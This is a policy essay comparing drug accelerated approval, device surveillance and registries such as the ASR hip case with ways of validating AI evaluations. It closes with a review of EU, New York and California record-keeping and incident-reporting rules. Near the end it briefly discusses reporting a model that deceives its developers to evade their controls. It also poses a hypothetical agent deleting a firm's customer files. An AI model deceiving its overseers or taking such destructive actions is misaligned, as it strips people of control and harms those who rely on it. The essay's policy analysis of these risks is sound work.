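Better evidence seldom arrives after an accelerated approval is converted to a regular one. *Assessing Outcomes Emerging After Conversion to Regular Approval for Cancer Drug Indications* (2025) covers 77 confirmatory trials of converted cancer drugs. At conversion, 25 of the trials had shown that patients lived longer. After a median of five more years, a survival benefit had emerged for only seven other indications. In *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025), Liu said that FDA cannot ask for further clinical trials once it has converted an approval, and that makers have little reason to run a trial that might produce unfavorable results.

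An AI developer would make the same mistake by "confirming" one benchmark with a similar one.

Records from FDA and drug makers have nevertheless allowed researchers to test the original evidence. Using only information that existed on the day of approval, Tibau and colleagues graded the first trials on the European Society for Medical Oncology's scale for the size of a benefit. They found that 66% showed a low benefit. The odds of later withdrawal were 4.6 times as high for low-benefit indications as for the others (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 14.3). The interval is wide, but an archive of AI evaluations should make this kind of result possible.

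### Late trials and the 2022 reform

A maker can sell its drug during the confirmatory trial, so it loses little by finishing late, whereas a bad result may do it serious harm. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 government audit that found 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose trials were late. Delays continue, and *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 67 US cancer drugs awaiting confirmation, 18 of them past their deadline.

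Delaying a trial can also make it harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, got accelerated approval in 2009, before its confirmatory trials had started. The drug then became part of standard care, which made recruiting patients harder. A new trial is due to finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

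Congress responded in December 2022 by letting FDA require, "as appropriate," that a confirmatory trial start before the drug is approved or by a set date afterwards, according to FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The agency can also set enrolment targets, the trial's protocol and a completion date, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) explains. Drugmakers must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

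Under FDA's draft guidance, a confirmatory trial counts as "underway" only if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards that date and has begun to enrol patients. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’* reports that in March 2024 the agency refused to approve Regeneron's drug odronextamab, citing the state of enrolment in the drug's confirmatory trials.

The law allows FDA to require this but does not oblige it to, and FDA makes exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the US, before enrolment in the confirmatory trial had begun. The maker had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher that it would receive on approval. In October 2026 FDA announced a further initiative to make reviews of rare-disease drugs more flexible, according to *FDA 'reset' continues with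 new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026).

The case for starting confirmatory trials early rests mainly on older approvals. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was under way at accelerated approval and 5.6 years when it was not. A trial already under way has a head start, and makers may also start sooner when they expect good results. In the study, drugs that later proved to extend life converted faster than others. Requiring every maker to start early might therefore save less time than the 2.8-year difference suggests. The study covers approvals up to 2022, so it can't show what the reform has changed.

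Withdrawals seem to be getting faster as well. FDA took 11 months to overcome the appeal over Avastin and 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Under the new procedure, it withdrew Pepaxto, a cancer drug, seven months after proposing to. Makers have contested only these three withdrawals, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### The case for approving early

Defenders of the pathway can point to patients who would otherwise have died waiting. Early successes included drugs for HIV and imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck credits the pathway with bringing its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner.

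About 179,000 people on Medicare, which covers Americans aged 65 and over, received a cancer drug while it was available only through accelerated approval. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they gained a total of 76,164 years of life, or about five months each on average.

The average gain comes from a very uneven distribution, in which three of the 90 indications accounted for 68% of the total. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug that extends life, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. The additional cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These figures support arguments both for and against accelerated approval. A policy whose benefits come from a few large successes will always produce many disappointments, so it needs a quick way to find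 them and stop paying for them.

When critics complain that few trials show longer survival, defenders can also fairly reply that a drug may work even if its trial shows no survival benefit. Many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their disease gets worse. This is humane, but it narrows the difference in survival between the groups and can hide a real benefit.

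Regular approval does not always require a stricter test than accelerated approval, which at least comes with a duty to check the drug's benefit later. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates.

### What carries over to AI

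Three features of the pathway suit AI well, and three depend on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

| Feature | In accelerated approval | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Named follow-up study | A confirmatory trial | Carries over, for example as an audit of a random sample of replies |
| Due date | A target completion date, usually years away | Carries over, but has to fall within weeks or months |
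| Consequence | Withdrawal of the indication | Carries over to hosted models and contracts, but not to downloaded weights |
| Randomised patients | Chance decides who gets the drug | Possible for some filters and products, rare for whole models |
| Stable product | The same molecule throughout | Developers change models, instructions and filters while people use them |
| Agreed outcome | Survival, or how patients feel and function | No common measure of harm |

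The council with the tenants' chatbot could use the first three directly. It has so far sent all eviction questions to staff. Suppose the supplier offers a better version and the council wants to use it for these questions before winter. The council could approve that one use provisionally and specify a study in which two housing officers will judge 1,000 randomly chosen replies about evictions by 30 April. If more than 2% of the replies contain a serious error, or the officers miss the deadline, the council will send eviction questions to staff again.

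The penalty for an unfinished study matters as much as the error limit, because without it the supplier could keep the contract by handing over the logs late. As with the 2022 reform, the council should also have the study under way before it switches the feature on, with the logging in place and the officers at work. At that stage it can still send a random half of eviction questions to staff for comparison. Once every tenant uses the chatbot, the council will no longer have a comparison group, much as patients for the Folotyn trial became hard to find.

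A consequence is credible only if someone will impose it on a popular product. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in children, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, but FDA gave it regular approval for children who could walk. After several patients died of liver failure, FDA demanded a halt to shipments, then let shipments resume for patients who could walk after families protested. Users who rely on an AI model may also resist its withdrawal. A company will find it easier to act on a limit that it published before release.

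Writing down a threshold helps even when officials override it. Key FDA staff thought Exondys 51, a drug for the same disease, would need to raise a muscle protein to at least 10% of normal levels to be reasonably likely to help. FDA approved it in 2016 with levels below 1%. Because the staff's view is on record, critics can see how far the decision departed from it. The maker missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still has not produced it.

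The conditions missing for AI are harder to replace. Confirmatory trials take years, but a developer may replace its model within months, so a follow-up study of an AI model would mainly provide evidence about the testing method. Randomised trials that compare how people perform with and without a model come closest to a confirmatory trial, but they measure what people can do with the model's help, not real-world outcomes.

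Surrogate endpoints in drug trials also predict benefits, whereas the AI tests that matter most for release predict harms. A trial with a few hundred patients can reveal a large benefit, but it will usually miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000. This is why drug regulators also rely on adverse-event reporting and registries. Even a well-designed confirmatory study of an AI model could show that the model is useful without showing that it is safe.

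Under accelerated approval, FDA checks drugs one at a time, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues find that it has no process for reconsidering a surrogate when confirmatory trials fail. When a manufacturer withdraws a drug, confidentiality rules often keep outsiders from learning whether the drug, the trial or the surrogate was at fault. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that FDA publish the evidence for each surrogate, review it every year and drop surrogates that do not predict clinical outcomes. An AI regulator could do this from the start by publishing the tests it accepts, the outcomes each one has predicted or missed, and the date of the next review.

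## Drug and device surveillance and registries compared with AI

Medical regulators also use post-market surveillance, the collection of safety and performance data after a product goes on sale, to catch rare harms that trials miss. For drugs and devices, they rely mostly on four methods: reports of suspected harm, searches of health records, follow-up studies that a regulator orders, and patient registries. These methods differ mainly in whether anyone knows how many people used the product and whether anyone checks on users who did not report a problem.

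### Reports of suspected harm

FDA has long kept reports of problems with drugs in a database called FAERS and reports of problems with devices in one called MAUDE. Reporting a device problem is voluntary for patients and doctors but mandatory for manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals, according to FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*. FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. In March 2026 FDA began to merge seven databases, which together receive about six million reports a year, into one system called AEMS. It planned to add MAUDE by the end of May.

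An adverse event report takes little effort to file and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for, but it can't establish a rate. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, compare devices or follow changes over time. A better search tool will not remove these limits, because many events go unreported, often nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and FDA does not know how often people use each device.

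*Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* (Pane, Verhamme and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,377 MAUDE reports from 2008 to 2017 on one type of hip implant. The manufacturer DePuy accounted for 1,528 of them and its competitor Stryker for 546. DePuy's implants may have failed more often, but DePuy may also have sold more of them or reported more diligently. In 45% of the reports the problem with the device was "unknown", and the manufacturer had examined the implant in only 18% of cases.

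Pane and colleagues also found that every report had come through a manufacturer and none directly from a patient or clinician. That may be an artefact of how they selected reports, which was by the manufacturer's name in FDA's main file. According to FDA, the manufacturer fields in that file are empty for voluntary reports.

### Record searches and ordered studies

FDA uses its Sentinel system to search for harm rather than wait for reports of it. FDA writes a query, for example to count how many new users of a drug had serious bleeding within three months. Insurers and health systems run the query on their own records and send back totals. Because the records include people who took the drug and came to no harm, FDA can calculate a rate of harm and compare it with another drug's.

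After FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. A search with a pilot version of Sentinel found that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, an older drug. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding when the drug was new. (A later study of older patients did find more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran, but less in the brain.)

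Sentinel depends on records that insurers and hospitals keep for other purposes, so it misses harms that never lead to a diagnosis or a bill. Insurance claims also seldom show which model of implant a patient received. AI developers could answer a similar query from their usage logs without sharing any conversations, but the logs would contain even less about what happened to people afterwards.

FDA can also order makers of certain higher-risk devices to run follow-up studies. Researchers can then measure things missing from reports and bills, such as the amount of metal in patients' blood. These studies tend to start late because FDA often orders them after a scare. It ordered studies of metal-on-metal hips in May 2011, more than eight months after the maker of the most notorious hip recalled it worldwide.

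Choosing which devices to study before safety concerns arise is difficult. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a ten-year period. More than a third later had a serious recall, and the recalled devices had no consistent characteristics that could have identified them in advance.

### Registries of patients and registries of trials

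A product registry enrols everyone who receives a product, records which version they received and when, and tracks what happens to them afterwards. Australia's national joint replacement registry, for example, records hip and knee replacements and every later operation to replace a failed implant (a revision).

Exposure in such a registry is the total time its implants have been in place. A thousand hips followed for an average of three years make 3,000 "component-years", and 60 revisions among them give a rate of 2 per 100 component-years. Some registries flag any implant with a rate above 1.3 per 100.

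A trial registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, lists studies rather than the people who use a product. Researchers are supposed to enter a description of each study before it begins, so that others can tell if a result goes missing or the plan changes.

*Early Identification of Poorly Performing Implants in Michigan* gives the example of the Vanguard XP knee, which FDA cleared for sale in March 2013. Researchers in Denmark listed a trial of the implant on ClinicalTrials.gov but never posted results there. In 2020, they published an article recommending against it. Until then, anyone reading the registry entry could see that evidence ought to exist, but not how the patients were doing.

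AI evaluation needs something like a trial registry to register forecasts and something like a product registry to supply the outcomes that test them.

### How registries exposed the ASR hip

DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, made the ASR hip in two versions. The resurfacing version capped the top of the thighbone, while the total hip replaced it. In both, a metal surface moved inside a metal cup.

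European rules at the time did not require DePuy to test the resurfacing version of its ASR hip in patients before selling it. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, reports that DePuy tested the hips in simulators, machines that move an artificial joint and measure its wear. Its sales representatives showed surgeons photographs in which the fluid around the ASR was clear and the fluid around a rival hip was dark with metal. An article published with the photographs indicated that the laboratory had changed the ASR's fluid and photographed the two hips at different times, which surgeons could not tell from the photographs alone.

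The registries told a different story. The dates below come from Cohen, from Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, part of a Senate inquiry, and from the registry's director, Graves (2011), in *What is happening with hip replacement?*

| Date | Event | Revision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Australian surgeons begin to use both versions | Unknown |
| 2006 | Australian registry publishes first concerns about resurfacing | Raised, but less than twice the normal rate |
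| September 2007 | Registry tells the regulator that resurfacing is an outlier | 5.2% after two years |
| September 2008 | Registry tells the regulator that the total hip is an outlier too | More than twice the normal rate |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia | – |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both worldwide, citing new UK registry data | UK, after five years: resurfacing 12%, total hip 13% |
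| Mid-2011 | Graves publishes newer Australian figures | After six years: resurfacing 11.1%, total hip 13.6% |

Surgeons expect about 1% of hips to need revision each year, so a rate of 5.2% after two years (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 7.6%) was well above normal. The registry calls an implant an outlier if its revision rate is more than twice that of all others in its class combined and the difference is statistically significant. By 2011, the total hip's revision rate from 18 months after surgery was 4.9 times that of the comparison hips.

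DePuy blamed surgeons and circulated a paper by one of the hip's designers, which argued that the Australian figures did not allow for the time surgeons need to learn resurfacing. The registry could check this because it had data on all the surgeons. Those who did many of the operations had the same failure rate as those who did few, so Graves concluded that the device was at fault.

Even so, more than two years passed between the outlier finding and the Australian withdrawal. Parliament's inquiry found that the regulator received the registry's data in September 2007 but its expert group did not review them until May and June 2008. The group thought the difficulty of the operation might explain the failures and supported extra training for surgeons. The registry reported in September 2008 that the total hip was failing too, but the group did not meet again until December 2009. The regulator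 explained that it had been reviewing how it used registry data, partly to make sure it treated companies fairly.

Graves reports that the registry's findings significantly reduced Australian surgeons' use of the ASR before DePuy withdrew it. Some surgeons kept implanting it, though, and patients who received an ASR hip in those two years told the inquiry that they would have refused it if they had known.

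The committee also thought the registry's threshold of twice the normal rate was somewhat arbitrary. A lower threshold might have caught the resurfacing version in 2006, but it would also have flagged more implants, and the regulator was already behind. At the December 2009 meeting, about 30 implants with high revision rates were awaiting review, and the group considered only ten because manufacturers had been slow to respond.

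### Why individual reports were less conclusive

Surgeons in the north of England saw the same failures in their own patients. From early 2007 Tony Nargol found destroyed muscle and soft tissue when he reopened ASR hips, and in 2008 he and his colleagues described ten women with this damage at a meeting that DePuy and the UK regulator attended. These cases were good evidence that the hip could cause serious damage, but they could not show how often it did so in other surgeons' patients, so the company could still blame surgical technique. In an internal email that Cohen quotes, someone at DePuy was "sure" that technique had caused Nargol's complications.

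Nargol told Cohen that some surgeons with ties to DePuy stopped using the hip and did not report what they had seen. The UK regulator refused to release the reports it received, so nobody outside it can establish how many there were or when they arrived, or prove that they were slower than the registry. Public evidence does show that DePuy cited registry data when it recalled the hip worldwide.

Registries are not always the first source to warn of a problem with an implant. Ren, Hoogervorst and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, picked 30 hip and knee implants at random and found published warnings about 21 of them. Registries had flagged 18 of these, research papers eight, and safety notices on regulators' websites seven. Registries, papers and notices had each been first for three implants. The main advantage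 of registries in this sample was that they missed fewer of the implants with warnings. The notices were often about minor problems, such as a wrong label, which was the subject of eight of the 17 distinct notices.

Revision rates depend on patients' and surgeons' decisions to operate, so they leave out people who live with a painful hip, and they can rise after a public warning. Cohen reports that the ASR's revision rate in the UK registry stood at 7.5% until the UK regulator issued an alert about metal-on-metal hips in 2010, and then rose quickly. Without the alert, surgeons would probably have waited longer to revise some of these hips. The Australian figure from 2007 is better evidence about the hip in this respect, because it came before most of the publicity.

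A registry also seldom shows why a device failed. Ren and colleagues describe the Continuum hip cup, for which registries in Australia and Finland found too many early revisions. It took a clinical study to trace the problem to a liner that covered too little of the joint, which made dislocation more likely.

### What device identifiers add

A unique device identifier is a code that a manufacturer puts on a device or its packaging. One part identifies the make and version, and the other identifies the batch or individual item, for instance by serial number. MAUDE has fields for the code, but FDA removes serial numbers before publication.

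Brand names are a poor substitute for a common device identifier. Ren and colleagues searched for safety notices by manufacturer and brand, and had to discard 24 of the 72 they found because those concerned surgical kits or other variants sold under the same name. Pane and colleagues recommend putting a common identifier on the device, in the patient's medical record and in the registry, so that analysts can link a report of a broken implant to the number of people who have the same implant.

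Identifiers also help after a recall if someone has recorded which patient received which device. Australia's regulator had no information on which patients had an ASR hip, so it relied on industry and professional bodies to pass on news of the recall. One patient told the inquiry about 15 months of consultations with various doctors, and first suspected the implant after watching a television programme.

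A dated model version, the obvious equivalent for AI, may not be specific enough. In the study by Ren and colleagues, ten of the 12 registry warnings about hips concerned a particular pairing of cup and stem. AI models also behave differently in different combinations. For example, the CORE-Bench results for two Claude models changed when testers changed the agent software. An AI identifier could copy the two-part design, with one part for the model version and another for the instructions, filters and tools around it. Analysts could then pool all deployments of a model or examine one configuration separately.

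The ASR also shows why recording shared parts is useful. Both versions had the same cup, but when the resurfacing version became an outlier in 2007, nobody immediately suspected the total hip. Many AI products similarly share one underlying model. If a tutoring app and a medical assistant both started to invent references, an analyst could connect the two only if both incident reports named the model.

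### Surveillance of medical AI so far

FDA's device rules already cover medical AI products, so these products show how well this kind of surveillance works for software. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some makers may have unpublished plans, but hospitals cannot hold them to those.

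MAUDE does not fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that much of the information was missing, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing about some of the most important risks, such as a mismatch between the patients in the training data and those on whom hospitals use the device. The reporting form suits mechanical failures such as a broken screw, but it has no obvious place to record that a model works less well at one hospital than at another.

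*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared up to July 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 5.8% of them, while only 5.2% had any reported adverse event. This suggests that many faults are found by means other than adverse event reports, though it does not prove under-reporting, because a company can recall a product before it hurts anyone. Both rates were lower than for other devices that FDA had cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, or their mistakes may be harder to notice. For example, a doctor may never learn that software missed a tumour on a scan.

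Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with two statistical tests. One asks whether the patients or their data have changed since deployment. The other asks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin fixed beforehand:

earlier performance − current performance > agreed margin

If a tool was right in 90% of cases before deployment and the hospital sets a margin of five percentage points, the test looks for evidence that accuracy is now below 85%. Someone still has to find out the right answer for a sample of recent cases, and in medicine the answers often arrive late or not at all. Dolin and colleagues leave out language models because they consider monitoring still unsolved even for simpler tools that make one kind of prediction.

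### What AI policy has taken from FDA

Two policy institutes have studied FDA in detail as a model for governing AI in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares large general-purpose models with FDA's highest-risk class of devices. It concludes that the models are at least as complex and may pose risks just as severe. It proposes that regulators approve such models before release, and much of the rest concerns what happens afterwards:

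- Developers and the companies that build on their models would disclose incidents, including near misses.
- Products would name their underlying model to users.
- Companies would have to restrict or retire a model that proved harmful, and hosting services would help remove it.
- Regulators could require developers to produce new evidence, much as FDA can order a follow-up study.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more doubtful about approving general-purpose models. It calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and argues that FDA's methods carry over best to finished applications, where testers can check whether a product is safe and effective for a given purpose. Nobody can list all the possible harms of an underlying model in advance, and AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which addresses system-wide risks, may be a better guide for such models.

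AI Now values FDA most for the information it produces. Companies had to study their drugs to get them approved, and over time this taught everyone more about how drugs work. The institute also wants evidence that AI products deliver their promised benefits, since safety data alone cannot show whether a risk is worth taking. It warns that FDA's power is greatest before approval and drops sharply once a product is on sale, though doctors and insurers provide a further check by refusing products they distrust. The ASR hip in Australia fits this account, since surgeons cut back on using it while the slow regulator was still deliberating.

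For validating tests, AI Now's argument for measuring outcomes in specific applications is stronger, because "failure" has a clear meaning only for a particular use. Naming the underlying model, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, is still necessary because a fault in a shared model may show up only when someone pools data from many applications.

### Objections to the comparison

A regulator can judge a medical device against its stated purpose. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health*, point out that language models can do many things nobody designed them for, and that no one can track their use outside approved purposes. Medical devices are sometimes used without approval too. FDA never approved the ASR resurfacing hip, yet some US surgeons implanted it. But every implant requires an operation in a hospital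 that keeps records, whereas people can use a chatbot for medical advice at home without anyone recording it.

Ong and colleagues also describe errors that become impossible to trace. AI "scribes" draft a doctor's notes from the consultation they listen to. If a scribe invents an allergy and the doctor misses it, later notes may repeat the error until nobody can tell where it came from. A failed hip implant is easier to trace because it stays in the patient's body.

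The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges further limits. The FDA mostly assesses products for narrow uses, so its methods may miss unexpected abilities and risks to society. Compliance is expensive, which could favour the largest companies, and regulators of new technology often depend on the industry for expertise.

These objections are strong against a registry of everyone who uses a general chatbot, but weaker against a registry of organisations that use AI for one defined task. Suppose 190 councils use chatbots to answer tenants' questions about housing, and each registers the product, its version and the date it went live. They agree to count a failure whenever a council takes its chatbot off a topic because of errors. Within a year, eight of the 40 councils with product A (20%) have done this, compared with nine of the 150 with other products (6%). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap,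 so product A would be an outlier by the Australian registry's rule. If only ten councils had product A and two had restricted it, the rate would still be 20%, but chance could easily explain it.

The registry would not need any tenant's conversations. Evaluators could look up product A's scores in the councils' pre-purchase tests and check whether those tests had given any warning.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because their developers do not know how many copies are in use. A company or council that runs such a model could enrol its own deployment, but nobody can enrol private users or count their failures.

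| In medicine | For AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Unique device identifier | Dated model version, plus a code for instructions, filters and tools | Well, if the code changes whenever the product does |
| Recipient | An organisation's deployment for one task, or a user | Well for deployments; poorly for users, who may be anonymous or have several accounts |
| Date of surgery | Date the deployment switched to that version | Well |
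| Revision surgery | A failure defined in advance, such as taking a chatbot off a topic or undoing a coding agent's change | Partly, because no single failure suits every use |
| Other implants of the same class | Other products that do the same task | Partly, because customers may give them harder or easier work |
| Hospital that records each operation | Customer or hosting company | Partly, because the host sees the use and the customer sees the result |
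| Adverse-event report | Incident report | Well, including the missing denominator |
| Sentinel search | One query that several companies run on their own logs | Partly, because logs seldom show harm |
| Ordered follow-up study | Audit of a named product that a regulator requires | Well, where a regulator has the power |
| Trial registry | Registry of test plans and forecasts | Well |
| Enrolment of every recipient | Open-weight models run privately | No counterpart |
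| Recall | Withdrawal of a hosted version | Well for hosted models; no counterpart for downloaded copies |

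## Legal duties, access and incentives for keeping and linking records

An analyst can compare a test with its outcome only if somebody kept the test results, somebody reported the outcome, and both records identify the same model. Three sets of rules cover the developers of the most powerful models: an EU code of practice, a California law in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. These rules partly meet the first two conditions but do little to ensure that both records identify the same model.

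| | EU code | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | Detailed descriptions and results, kept for ten years | Published summaries; any redacted details kept for five years | Published summaries, as in New York |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
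| Joining the two | An incident can oblige the developer to revise its report on the model | No duty | No duty |

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* was published in July 2025. Companies that develop general-purpose models with systemic risk can sign it and use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Before such a model goes on sale, the company prepares a model report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

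The model report covers much of the evaluation record and the decision record. In it, the company lists the model's versions, supplies its standing instructions, and reports all relevant test results. The company explains how it ran and scored each test and how it drew out the model's abilities. It also explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to release the model, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons would no longer hold.

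Those conditions resemble a registered forecast, but the company does not have to attach a probability or a date to them. It may also express its estimate of a risk as a single word such as "moderate", which hardly any outcome could contradict. The code does call for one prediction that the AI Office could score. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and they may give a probability distribution. That prediction concerns what models can do rather than the harm they cause.

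The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These show what the test looks like, but if a model fails 3% of the questions, five random samples have only a 14% chance of including a failure. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but this helps only if the company still has them. The ten-year retention period, which starts when the model goes on sale, covers detailed descriptions of the model, the tests, their results and the safeguards, but the code does not mention individual responses in this requirement. Companies must also keep track of their key decisions, but the code sets no period for this.

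After release, companies must monitor the model until they retire it. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and log analysis that protects users' privacy. Companies must also give some outside evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. This would let evaluators repeat an old test while the model is still on sale.

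The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. They must update the AI Office every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. That report includes an analysis of the causes, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. Companies keep the incident file for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later.

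Recital (j), one of the code's opening statements of purpose, explains why companies need to start keeping records before anything goes wrong. Information about the events behind an incident is often scattered, and it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company hears of it. Suppose an AI agent deletes a firm's customer files, and the firm traces the loss to the agent seven weeks later. The agent's instructions are in the firm's software, the model's responses are on a hosting company's servers, and only the developer knows which filters were active. If the hosting company deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The recital is about incidents, but test transcripts can be lost in the same way.

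The code also partly links tests to outcomes. A company must revise its model report if a serious incident or near miss undermines its reasons for releasing the model, or if new evidence suggests that its tests do not reflect behaviour outside the test environment. It must also add a safety margin to allow for the limits of its risk assessments, and the code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. A company can know that accuracy only if it has compared earlier assessments with outcomes, so considering it would require most of the steps from keeping records to making that comparison.

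Other parts of the code make that comparison difficult. An incident report does not have to state the model's exposure (how much people had used it) or identify the test that should have given a warning. The regular six-monthly updates apply only to a company's most capable models, and the company can skip an update if it will launch a more capable model within a month. The report on an older model may therefore no longer be updated just as evidence about its outcomes accumulates.

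### New York dropped its duty to keep replicable records

New York came close to requiring proper test records. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. For a model in use for six years, that would have been 11 years, a year longer than under the EU code.

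The March 2026 amendments removed this duty. Hochul signed them on March 27, eight days after the original law was due to take effect. The amending law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one with no requirement to keep replicable test records. The current section, the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), dates from April 3. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked on October 24, has the same wording.

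From January, large developers will instead have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule covers only details that a developer wrote into the document and then redacted, so it does not require a company that summarises a test in one sentence to keep the transcripts.

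The change attracted little notice. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two versions, does not mention it, though it covers several other deleted provisions, including a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also reports that the amendments dropped an annual independent audit. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Legislature includes the audit requirement, but the signed version of the section does not.

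New York's regulator could restore part of what the state's law lost when it was amended. The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. A rule requiring developers to state the model version and the amount of use in every incident report seems to fit that power. It is less clear that the office could order developers to keep unpublished test transcripts, because the power concerns reporting and publication. According to Cooley, California's law gives its regulator no similar power.

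### Incident reports that are hard to match with tests

The two states' laws cover much the same models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later modifications, and New York adopted the same threshold. Their incident reporting rules differ mainly in the deadline. New York gives developers 72 hours to report from when they establish, or have enough facts to reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred.

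For validation, the content of incident reports matters more than their speed. New York's reporting form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was linked to the developer's internal use of a model. The form need not include the model version or the amount of use. The reports will be exempt from state public-records law. The office will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, starting in 2028, so outside researchers will have almost nothing to match with a test.

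Few events will qualify for reporting. In both states, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York also counts some smaller events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Years could pass without a report in either state. The EU code has a lower threshold, which serious harm to one person's health would meet. But neither the state laws nor the EU code covers frequent, mild failures such as calculator hacking, which analysts could learn from fastest.

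One of New York's categories could still be useful. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Evaluators already test models for deception before release. If each report named the model version, the office could look up the earlier test result and check whether the model had shown signs of deception.

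### Testing agreements and federal bills

Developers and government testers could agree on better records by contract, but little about their agreements is public. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its testers access to major new models before and after release. Access after release lets testers repeat a test, but it does not give them data on what happened when people used the model. The White House's voluntary framework was still unpublished in September 2026, and the published testing times for the UK's AI Security Institute do not show what records it keeps.

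None of this shows whether the agreements provide for an archive or for later outcome data. The institutes could show this by publishing the clauses on retention and on data after release, which would reveal no test questions and few, if any, trade secrets.

Congress is considering compulsory tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under discussion in early December: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation regime, and the government could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before each release of an advanced model. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

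Powers like these concern the decision to release a model. A regulator could use all of them without keeping any transcripts or finding out what happened afterwards. Compulsory testing would produce many more evaluations made for decisions, but these would become validation evidence only if the law or the regulator's rules also required archives and outcome data.

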